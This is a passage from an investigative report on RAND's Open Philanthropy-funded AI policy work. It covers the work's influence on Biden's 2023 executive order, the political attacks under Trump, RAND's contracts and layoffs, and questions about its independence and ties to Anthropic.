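Some of these provisions would probably have appeared without RAND. The cloud rules extended a policy from 2021, and the order told officials to use existing government guidance on DNA screening where appropriate. NIST already had a framework for managing AI risks, and Biden asked it to build on that. The White House also had its own staff who knew the subject, such as Ben Buchanan, though the Washington Examiner does not say he drafted the order.

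RAND more likely affected the details, possibly the threshold of 10²⁶ operations or the duty to report how companies protected their weights. The reporting duty is a candidate because Matheny and his colleagues were studying the theft of weights that year. Such details matter in regulation. If Biden had set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, both models in the worked example would have been above it.

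Open Philanthropy could still have influenced the order without RAND, however. If RAND had declined to help, officials could have turned to CSET, whose director testified beside Alstott that September, or to one of the newer groups Matsakis described, and the order might have looked much the same. RAND's own contribution may therefore have been fairly small, while Open Philanthropy's contribution through all the people and institutions it funded was considerably larger.

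Later events show that officials can reach similar policies without sharing the donor's outlook. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but by May 2026 it was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The administration issued its own order on advanced AI that June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, although the new order relies on voluntary oversight.

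That same month the administration went further than Biden had when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively creating a licensing regime. Export controls on AI models had been first on Muehlhauser's list, but the 2023 order left them out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for models, with rules the administration has not published.

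Even without RAND, the government would probably have moved toward some kind of reporting or testing as AI became more capable, perhaps a few years later. The Trump administration is an imperfect comparison because its officials could copy parts of Biden's order, AI systems were far more powerful in 2026, and RAND had continued to offer the new administration advice on AI.

### What did the requirements do before Trump revoked them?

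By January 29, 2024, about when the 90-day deadline ran out, Commerce had begun requiring reports. It announced the requirement on social media and emphasized the results of safety tests. When the Institute for Law & AI later wrote its memorandum, Commerce had not published further details or proposed a formal rule. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement which companies had reported, what they had disclosed, or whether any official had acted on the disclosures.

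The government could have learned from the reports which companies were planning the largest training runs and how well they guarded the results. Officials had no comparable legal right to this information before. But they could not use the reporting rule to delay a model that did badly in its tests.

The DNA provisions moved more slowly. The White House had 180 days to write the screening framework, and federal research funders then had another 180 days to make its use a condition of their grants. The second deadline fell in late October 2024, less than three months before Biden left office.

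The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Before then, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies had been required to report for just under a year when the requirement ended.

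## What other access did RAND's position bring, and how well has it lasted?

The reporting requirement that RAND staff helped shape lasted less than a year. Matheny and his colleagues had other ways to reach people in Congress, federal agencies and AI companies who make decisions about AI. But those people may listen to RAND and still do what they would have done anyway, and they may invite its staff more for RAND's name than for its research.

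### Testimony to Congress

RAND's president, Matheny, testified about AI to the Senate's homeland security committee on March 8, 2023, and RAND published the testimony as *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND the following month, so those gifts had not yet paid for any research there when he testified. The senators must have wanted to hear from him because of his career, RAND's reputation, or both.

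RAND's name probably also helped Jeff Alstott get his hearing that September. The donor-funded AI program was only months old then, and RAND did not publish its full reports on biological attacks and model weights until 2024. The executive order six weeks later covered most of the subjects he raised, but Congress has not passed a law requiring the independent safety assessments he proposed.

Congress still listens to RAND on some subjects. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress and lobbying, RAND's Lisa Saum-Manning testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2025 on how the United States sells weapons to other governments. She drew on a year-long study with more than 100 interviews, so the research probably mattered a good deal in her case. In March 2026, a witness at a House hearing on flood insurance cited another RAND study. Both hearings took place under a Republican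 Congress, but neither was about AI, so they don't show whether that Congress would listen to RAND on AI.

### Requests from agencies

The White House's request for help with the executive order was unusual for RAND because it led so quickly to a major policy. In its review of the year, RAND (2025) describes more typical requests. The Army, for example, asked how best to combine soldiers with AI-guided machines. RAND's researchers warned that trust would be the main difficulty and advised the Army to start the machines on simple tasks, as it would a new recruit. RAND does not say whether the Army took the advice.

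RAND has a stronger claim to have influenced the Army's use of drones. Its researchers found that some units had little experience with drones, partly because their leaders worried about losing or damaging them. The Pentagon later ordered units to train more with drones and overcome "risk aversion". That order addressed the problem RAND had described, but armies had already learned from the war in Ukraine how much drones mattered, so the study may have made little difference.

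This is RAND's ordinary business, which it would probably have had without Open Philanthropy's gifts. The same is true of many clients listed in RAND's *How We Are Funded*. In fiscal 2025 they included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the State Department's special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both offices dealt with AI, but RAND does not say what their projects were about.

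The list also includes the Commerce Department, which would be an important client for AI risk research because it administers export controls and runs the federal center that tests AI models. But the only Commerce office RAND names there is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which studies weather and the oceans. RAND's *National Security Research Division* also lists Commerce as a recent sponsor of security research, again without giving the topic.

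### People who moved into government

Matheny was still running IARPA in 2017 when he gave a talk urging effective altruists to take government jobs. Fox News quotes him saying that even people in "fairly junior positions" can "wield incredible influence". He added that contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside.

RAND later offered both routes, since TASP's fellows could advise officials and some of its alumni took government jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, placed AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board in September 2024, according to a letter Senator Cruz sent him, which the Senate Commerce Committee published.

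Someone who works at the National Security Council has far more access than a witness at a hearing. But they no longer work for RAND, and TASP has not said which decisions its alumni changed. RAND's standing probably helps fellows get hired more than its findings do, because agencies can more easily hire someone who has worked with Pentagon officials and can get a security clearance.

### Chip export controls

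The United States first imposed broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, six months before Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND. Any influence Matheny had on that decision came mainly from his earlier White House job. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, whom the news site Semafor called "one of the key architects" of the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner.

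RAND's own work on chips came later. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* does not name any rule that the compute program influenced. Any TASP alumni at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, may well have used what they learned at RAND, but overlap in subject and staff doesn't show that RAND's research changed a rule.

The policy has also been less durable than its supporters hoped. The Trump administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports, and later agreed to let Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices sell AI chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was "instrumental" in that deal, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks business influence on government. Sacks had far better access to the president than RAND's researchers did. China has so far stopped its companies from buying the chips.

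### AI companies and their models

AI companies have less reason than federal agencies to care about RAND's history with the Pentagon, but at least one major developer has used RAND's five security levels. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, used them to recommend how well developers should protect the weights of different models.

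Here the content of RAND's work seems to have mattered more than its reputation. Companies needed a common way to describe security, and RAND had produced one they could use without accepting all of RAND's advice. Its reputation may have helped too, since the research team had drawn on government security specialists as well as people at the companies.

A company can use RAND's scale without committing to a high level of security. It still decides which models to protect and how much, and outsiders can do little to check whether it has reached the level it names. RAND influenced the terms at least one company uses to describe its security, which is a smaller effect than changing how much the company spends on it.

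Canary's evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic also depended on the companies' cooperation. METR evaluates models without running a Pentagon research center, so technical skill probably matters more to developers than RAND's place in the defense establishment. The companies can still release a model whatever the tests find.

### Cruz's letter to Matheny

On September 13, 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Cruz wrote to Matheny about the executive order. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in drafting it, and to identify:

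- everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised federal officials about it;
- everyone RAND had hired from the federal government since Biden signed it;
- everyone whom another organization had paid for work at RAND since Biden took office;
- every federal grant or contract since then that concerned AI or misinformation.

The request about outside pay would have covered any fellows at RAND whose salaries came from a group such as Horizon. Cruz also invited people who knew about these matters to contact his office through a whistleblower address.

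He presented the order as part of a Biden administration effort to control speech. He repeatedly called Vice President Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate for president, the "AI Czar", and wrote that leaders of organizations and companies he linked to RAND were funding her campaign. The letter was therefore partly about the election, but it was reasonable for a senator to ask who had written federal policy.

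Much of Cruz's evidence about speech concerned work with no evident connection to Open Philanthropy. He cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts for RAND to research misinformation, one from September 2021 and another, awarded without competition, from June 2022, as well as a RAND report on how false information might spread in virtual worlds. He concluded from these that RAND had supported the censorship of Americans on social media, but he did not identify any post removed because of RAND.

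RAND works on many subjects, and its advice on AI gave a hostile senator a reason to look into the rest of its federal work. He found misinformation contracts, which a small AI think tank would not have had, and they helped him present rules about biological weapons and stolen models as a threat to free speech.

Cruz also objected to an April 2024 paper on AI-generated misinformation by RAND's Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra. They had warned that a new president could overturn the executive order, which happened nine months later, and suggested that Congress consider more lasting laws.

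As the committee's top minority-party member, Cruz could ask RAND for documents but could not force it to provide them alone. He became chairman in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order. It is unclear whether RAND ever answered him. Later articles critical of Matheny in Fox News and the Washington Examiner do not mention a reply.

### Criticism from Trump's allies

In September 2025, Fox News described Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's plans for American dominance in AI. Its main source, an unnamed former Defense Department official, said Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview". In his 2017 talk, Matheny had openly encouraged effective altruists to work in and around government, which supports part of this claim. But the official did not name anyone Matheny had placed or a decision they had changed.

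RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted a wide range of views and simply encouraged talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that much of its analysis dealt with key parts of Trump's own AI Action Plan, including model evaluations, secure data centers, energy, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

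Those subjects match the work of RAND's AI center. Most of them also interest a donor worried about catastrophe, so RAND could offer the new administration much of the same research under a different description. But that description left out the risk to humanity. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who heads the division that includes the center, said that failing to prepare for the changes he expected from AI could be catastrophic for "humanity itself" as well as for US security.

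Sacks's criticism was potentially more serious because he worked in the White House. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", financed by effective altruist billionaires, had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a small group of donors. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as the largest donor by far.

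Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A poll cannot show that donors caused that gap, which could have many causes. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognized. In Roytburg's account, neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt mentions RAND, so the attack affected RAND only as one of Open Philanthropy's many grantees. Sacks had left his post by June 2026, when Fortune (2026) called him the "former AI czar".

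The Washington Examiner's April 2026 report had more to do with RAND, but it was about CSET and Matheny's time in the White House. It mentioned RAND mainly as his current employer, which the newspaper contacted for his comments. Like Fox News, the Examiner focused on Matheny. RAND's AI program is especially vulnerable to criticism of him because Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend its gifts. A Pentagon office that wants a study of air bases has much less reason to care what he said in 2017.

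### The layoffs of October 2025

RAND laid off 192 people in October 2025. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reports that 73 of them worked at its headquarters in Santa Monica, where it had about 800 employees. They held 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioral or social scientists and three engineers.

Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, a summary of a Los Angeles Daily News report, puts the cut at more than 11 percent of RAND's staff. It also cites RAND's tax documents for a figure of 2,396 employees in 2023, up from 2,211 in 2021. The 192 layoffs are only 8 percent of the 2023 figure, probably because a tax return counts everyone who worked at RAND during the year, including those who left.

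RAND's spokesperson, Jeremy Rawitch, called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier, but he did not give a reason. Briefly describes the cuts as aligning resources with changes in the broader research environment, which is too vague to identify a cause.

Federal contracts pay for the core work of RAND's four FFRDCs and for much of its domestic research, including studies for the health and education departments. RAND's AI center relies more on donors, whose gifts had risen sharply in the fiscal year that ended three weeks before the layoffs. RAND did not say which divisions lost staff, so it is unclear whether the layoffs affected the AI program.

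### Which contracts did RAND keep?

RAND kept the Pentagon as a major client. In about July 2026 the Pentagon awarded RAND's National Defense Research Institute a $452.5 million order for studies, modeling and war games. The contract could reach $985.6 million with all its options, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. An earlier contract for the institute was worth up to $417 million over five years, according to GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract*.

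These figures do not show whether RAND will receive more each year than before. The Pentagon committed no money when it made the 2026 award, so RAND will earn the full amount only if officials keep ordering work. The notice gives August 1, 2026, as the completion date, which is almost certainly a mistake for a contract of this size. Still, officials do not normally award such a large contract to an institution they want to drop.

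Smaller orders support the same conclusion. The Air Force hired RAND, without competitive bidding, to help with decisions about space-based interceptors, weapons that would shoot down missiles from orbit. The Department of Homeland Security classed one of its RAND orders as exempt from the contract review by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Homeland Security later extended the order's possible end date from June to November 2027, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. That order pays for only about three full-time staff.

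The Institute for Defense Analyses, which also operates federal research centers, did not do as well. In 2025 the Pentagon ended all the work that the institute was doing for its weapons-testing office. The institute's president told his staff that the loss was "devastating" and that the institute could not keep its current number of employees, CBS News reported. A long relationship with the Pentagon is therefore weak protection when a new defense secretary cuts the office that orders the work. RAND had the advantage of many sponsors in several departments.

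Besides relying on its reputation, RAND hired Mercury Public Affairs, a lobbying firm, to represent it on homeland security research. One of the lobbyists was Bryan Lanza, a former senior adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. Legis1 thinks his background appealed to RAND because RAND wanted to protect its federal contracts. Legis1 reports that RAND paid about $538,000 before ending the arrangement in May 2026, but its quarterly figures add up to only $400,000, so the cost is uncertain. It found no policy change resulting from the lobbying.

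RAND also added trustees with experience in national security. In April 2026 its board elected Victoria Coleman, a former director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had run the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons (RAND (2026)). Both held those jobs during Trump's first term. Their presence makes it harder to portray RAND as an extension of the Biden administration, though it does not give RAND access to the White House.

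RAND's senior hires from the State Department and the Pentagon, Chorev and Jim Mitre, know how those agencies work, which can help RAND with career officials in any administration. That knowledge is less useful with a president's political advisers, who may distrust people with long government service.

### AI testing under Trump

By 2026 the Trump administration was taking up subjects that RAND had studied for years. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced that it would evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the planned process to approving a new drug. The administration justified the tests mainly by citing immediate threats to national security and said less about existential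 danger.

RAND had described its own work to Fox News in similar terms eight months earlier. The resemblance might make RAND a useful adviser, but officials could have reached the same position by watching AI models improve. Nusca names the center and the companies as participants in the tests but does not mention RAND.

In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). RAND and METR already do such evaluations through Canary, so the agreement could create demand for their work. But the companies would choose their own evaluators and could hire a commercial firm instead.

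On October 4, Trump also announced an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force, which was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It was to consult companies, public interest groups and religious organizations. Crowell & Moring's list of these groups does not include think tanks, but officials could still ask RAND for help.

The White House was meanwhile taking more direct control of testing. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's center, by then apparently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concerns that this could weaken the center's independence. If it does, outside evaluators such as RAND would become more valuable to the public, but they might also become less welcome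 to officials who want to control the results.

### Did RAND protect the AI work, or did the AI work expose RAND?

It did some of both, but so far the protection has been greater than the damage. RAND's AI center kept publishing through the political attacks, and Open Philanthropy approved a $10 million grant for Canary the same month Fox News published its article. The Pentagon continued to hire RAND, and none of the critics showed that RAND had lost a contract because of its work on AI risk.

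A separate institute would still have faced hostility. Sacks attacked Open Philanthropy's recipients as a group, and he would probably have objected even more to one that studied only AI risk. Fewer government officials would have known such an institute, because it would have had no work on other subjects, but it would also have had no homeland security contracts for a senator to question. RAND accepted a risk to a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a much smaller program.

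Being at RAND protected the research better than the researchers' influence on policy. RAND's usual clients are civil servants who outlast administrations, which helps explain why the Army and Air Force kept asking for studies after Trump returned. But its influence on Biden's executive order had depended on a president who wanted new AI rules. RAND's offer to help shape Trump's AI policy was public by September 2025. Its researchers may have advised his officials privately since then, but there is no documented case comparable to their work on Biden's order.

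## Did the philanthropic money weaken RAND's independence?

RAND's critics have not produced any instruction from Open Philanthropy telling RAND researchers what to find or recommend. But a donor can influence a research institution without giving instructions, and some RAND employees worried about this within months of the first gift.

### How a donor can influence research without giving orders

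The simplest way the money could have weakened RAND's independence is by influencing which topics it studied. A donor can fund research on one danger and not another, and every resulting study may still be honest. To show that this had happened, an outsider would need to know what RAND would have studied without the money. RAND's research plans from before the grants would help, as would a list of the proposals its managers rejected.

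A donor can also affect who does the work. If a new program recruits mainly people who share the donor's outlook, its staff may never think of some objections. The best evidence would come from comparing the people RAND hired with the qualified applicants it rejected.

Researchers who expect to need another grant may avoid results that could annoy the donor. This is closest to what people usually mean by bought research, and it can leave traces, such as a study that managers delayed or dropped, or a conclusion that changed between drafts without new evidence.

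Finally, the head of the institution may already agree with the donor, who then only has to increase that person's funding. Statements the leader made before the gifts would show this. It can look the same as a donor choosing the topic, because research on the donor's favorite subject grows in both cases. The difference is whether the leader would have chosen that subject with someone else's money.

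### What worried RAND's staff?

RAND held an all-staff meeting in October 2023, the month Biden signed the executive order on AI. Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon later obtained a recording and discussed it in a Politico newsletter interview, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). Some employees worried that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a vehicle for putting effective altruists' ideas into policy.

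Schreckinger writes of a "wave of internal concern" but does not say how many people spoke or where in RAND they worked. RAND had more than 2,000 employees, so a few speakers may not have represented the rest. But they knew more than outsiders about how RAND chose its projects, and they raised their concerns where their managers could hear them.

Schreckinger reports RAND's general position that Open Philanthropy's funding does not influence the substance of its policy recommendations. He does not report what managers told employees at the meeting. That month, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico for its investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that RAND had strict guidelines to stop any funder from influencing its analysis.

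These answers are denials that the donor changed RAND's conclusions. The employees worried about which ideas RAND was promoting and on whose behalf, which could be a problem even if every study was sound.

Sella Nevo, who then ran RAND's Meselson Center, answered the charge more directly in December 2023, telling VentureBeat that advising policymakers was "literally what we do" and that Politico's story had a conspiratorial tone. He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He added that its provisions on protecting model weights were already among the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained months before RAND's first report on the subject. If so, RAND had less influence on that part of the order than its research might suggest. But Nevo was speaking for his own center, and Politico's story was mainly about Jeff Alstott and his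 colleagues.

Bordelon described a wider problem in the newsletter. He said Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions beyond the area it wants a think tank to study, but gives so much money that Washington researchers who doubt its priorities hesitate to criticize them on the record. As a result, he said, think tanks repeat one another. He gave no example from RAND, and it is hard to measure how many researchers stay silent.

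In one of its newsletters, RAND published some disagreement among its own experts about AI. Jonathan Welburn feared that the owners of capital would end up with all the wealth and make all the decisions. Alstott worried that AI could help someone bring back smallpox, while Nidhi Kalra was less worried about AI than about problems such as climate change. This is good evidence that RAND had no official line on AI risk, although RAND risks much less by printing a few comments in a newsletter than by publishing a report that disputes the case for its AI program.

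### What can RAND's safeguards catch?

RAND has long based its claim to independence on its researchers' judgment rather than its sources of money. A blog post by Liao (2006) reproduces what appears to be an older version of RAND's standards, which defines independence as "intellectual independence, not financial independence, which RAND usually cannot claim". The blog is a weak source, but the admission is reasonable for an institution that does most of its work for paying clients. On its web page *Philanthropically Supported Research*, which lists nearly 700 items, RAND says its findings rest on evidence and so do not necessarily reflect donors' preferences.

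Peer review is the main protection for RAND's findings. RAND says that experts from inside and outside the institution review its research against six standards: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. A good reviewer should notice a weak method, a missing point of view or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. Reviewers also consider the research question to some extent, because the relevance standard covers whether a study is useful and timely. But a careful study of AI and biological weapons and a careful study of biased hiring software would both pass that test, and reviewers don't have to ask why RAND carried out one and not the other.

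Review also doesn't cover advice that RAND never publishes. On April 19, 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

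Hiday confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had made the request because the plan was not final. Drafts do circulate privately in Washington, but this one reached dozens of congressional staff members, presumably without RAND's usual review, and experts who might have disagreed could not respond because they had not seen it.

The conflict-of-interest checks that RAND describes work best for interests people can list on a form, such as shares or consulting fees. For example, RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) sets out a procedure that federal regulations require for studies funded by health agencies. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone has no financial interest to declare. RAND could not sensibly screen for such beliefs, because most experts have strong views about their subject.

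A funding disclosure must be specific for readers to judge whether the money might have mattered. RAND's 2024 weights report credited only unnamed "supporters", although VentureBeat had reported five months earlier that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the Meselson Center and the interim version of that report.

Even complete disclosure has limits. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a researcher named Sah said disclosure could improve advice only in professions whose norm is to put the patient, client or public first, because it then reminds advisers of their duty. Her clearest example was medicine, where bias falls after disclosure. RAND has a similar norm of public service, so disclosure should help there too. But a funding statement that mentions only "supporters" doesn't identify any particular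 interest for researchers to guard against.

### The ties to Anthropic

Critics and reporters have listed several personal ties between RAND, Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Most existed when Biden signed his executive order on AI, but some had ended by the time Senator Cruz wrote to Matheny in September 2024.

| Tie | October 30, 2023, when Biden signed the order | September 13, 2024, when Cruz wrote to Matheny |
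|---|---|---|
| Matheny a trustee at Anthropic | Yes | No, he left in December 2023 |
| Luke Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | Yes | No, he left in May 2024 |
| Tasha McCauley on OpenAI's board | Yes | No, she left in November 2023 |
| Matheny on the board of the Horizon Institute | Not established | Yes, according to Cruz |
| Horizon fellows at RAND | Yes | Yes, according to Cruz |
| Dustin Moskovitz's own stake in Anthropic | Yes | Yes, he gave it to his charity in 2025 |

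Matheny sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members had no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees could elect some of the company's directors, and would elect a majority within four years. This was meant to make the board accountable to people other than investors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search and announced them in September 2023.

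A year later, Cruz told Matheny that Matheny was still a trustee, citing in a footnote the 2023 announcement, which was out of date by then. Anthropic said Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to preempt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in a comment under Stein-Perlman's online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). VentureBeat had reported that his term was due to end on December 31, so it is unclear whether he left early or did not serve another term. Anthropic gave the departure little publicity, and Stein-Perlman, who was writing critically about the trust, complained that he had not known about it sooner.

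Cruz had the date wrong, but Matheny did hold his seat on Anthropic's trust while RAND's staff were helping with an order that would apply to the company if it trained a large enough model. The trust had little power then. The first director it is known to have appointed, Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. But the trustees could ask the company for information, some of which it could withhold, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also had a duty to make Anthropic balance its investors' interests against the public's.

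Hiday said RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts, and he described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee". This addressed Matheny's financial interests, but not the problem of one person having a formal role at an AI company while leading an institution that was advising the government on rules for such companies. In its notice, Anthropic accepted that this could be a conflict even though Matheny owned no shares.

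Anthropic has since chosen other think tank leaders as trustees, first Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security (Anthropic) and then Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic). So the company probably wanted Matheny at least as much for his knowledge of national security as for his links to effective altruism.

The gifts themselves raise a harder question because Muehlhauser recommended three of them, worth $18.5 million, while he was a director of Anthropic. Muehlhauser left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He had no pay or shares, but directors have a legal duty to their company, and he was choosing which policy researchers to fund while some of them were proposing rules for Anthropic. Cruz did not list this tie in his letter.

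Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder whom RAND thanked in its report on AI model weights, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he later worked on the company's safety strategy. Following the recommendations in RAND's report would have cost Anthropic money, so they are poor evidence that the relationship produced advice favorable to the company.

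### Horizon, OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment

Horizon pays the salaries of the fellows it places at RAND and in government. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy could support people at RAND through Horizon, separately from the gifts that Matheny could spend at his discretion.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that it had not played an active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not test applicants' beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the program would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular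 worldview. The program probably attracted like-minded applicants without excluding others.

Matheny sat on Horizon's board, so he helped oversee an organization that supplied staff to his own. He could avoid most of the conflict by staying out of decisions about fellows at RAND. Cruz offers no evidence that Matheny took part in such decisions, and Politico does not report how many fellows RAND had or what they worked on.

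McCauley is a weaker example. Cruz describes her as an adjunct management scientist at RAND and an advocate of effective altruism who had "just left" OpenAI's board, although she left ten months before his letter. He does not connect her to the executive order or to Open Philanthropy's gifts. She left the same month the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost most of the members who had wanted him gone. Cruz's footnote on her cites a 2024 news report about former OpenAI directors who warned against letting AI companies govern themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was serving OpenAI's commercial interests at RAND.

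Open Philanthropy got its money mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Cruz had the relationship backward when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Levine told Politico that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no shares.

Moskovitz had business links to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. He told Politico in 2023 that he would put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had made at least five of its six discretionary AI gifts to RAND by the time he gave the stake to his charity in 2025.

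The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $500 million. That is less than 3 percent of the nearly $19 billion fortune Politico reported for him in 2023, so the stake is unlikely to have been his main reason for funding AI policy. Since the transfer, he no longer stands to gain personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

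### Did the money favor distant risks over present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Open Philanthropy was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative dangers. She called the result "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". AI systems were already producing biased decisions and misinformation, and threatening copyright and privacy. She expected a focus on extinction to lead to the wrong laws.

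Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest, and that lawmakers who used that chance on distant threats would not get another for present ones. Some lawmakers were listening to warnings about distant threats. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

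Hiday replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. RAND can do both, since it has hundreds of researchers and a large budget for other subjects. It is less clear that Congress can. But most of the 2023 order dealt with matters such as jobs, civil rights and privacy, which is some evidence that attention to catastrophic risks does not crowd out other subjects.

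Public opinion may not have moved much toward the donors' concerns either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune in 2025 that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers billionaires talked about (Roytburg). He also pointed out that an argument isn't wrong just because some wealthy people support it. RAND's critics still have to show where the argument about catastrophic risk fails.

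In December 2023, Bordelon objected that there was too little evidence to justify so much spending. This was reasonable at the time, because RAND had not yet published its experiment on chatbots and biological attacks. But a shortage of evidence can also be a reason to pay for research. The objection is much stronger against Alstott's licensing plan, which he was already promoting to congressional staff, than against RAND's later studies.

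Another group of AI researchers told Bordelon that the technology would develop much as others had, with setbacks that people would have to cope with. He said this view attracted little money or attention. That fits the idea that donors influence a debate mainly by choosing what to fund, because few wealthy people feel an urgent need to pay for research showing that a new technology is fairly ordinary.

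### Did it favor rules that help large companies?

Cruz and Raji disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but both feared that the network around Open Philanthropy would protect the leading developers. Raji was concerned about licensing, which Matheny had recommended to a House committee and in The Washington Post. She argued that it would entrench the few companies that could cope with the requirements.

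Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources, and would give startups and independent researchers an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

Either Levine or Raji could be right, depending on where the government sets the threshold for requiring a license. Suppose a license costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.5 percent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, but 10 percent for one that spends $50 million. If the rules exempt the smaller company, it pays nothing and Levine is right. If the threshold is low, or the smaller company grows past it, Raji's argument becomes much stronger.

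The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Funding people who recommended a policy that Clark publicly opposed would have been a strange way for Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic through RAND.

Bordelon also heard a more cynical theory, that AI companies encouraged talk of extinction so that officials would neglect privacy and copyright rules, which could cost the companies money much sooner. He said that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger. But sincere researchers can still help the companies unintentionally if lawmakers focus on future models instead of present products.

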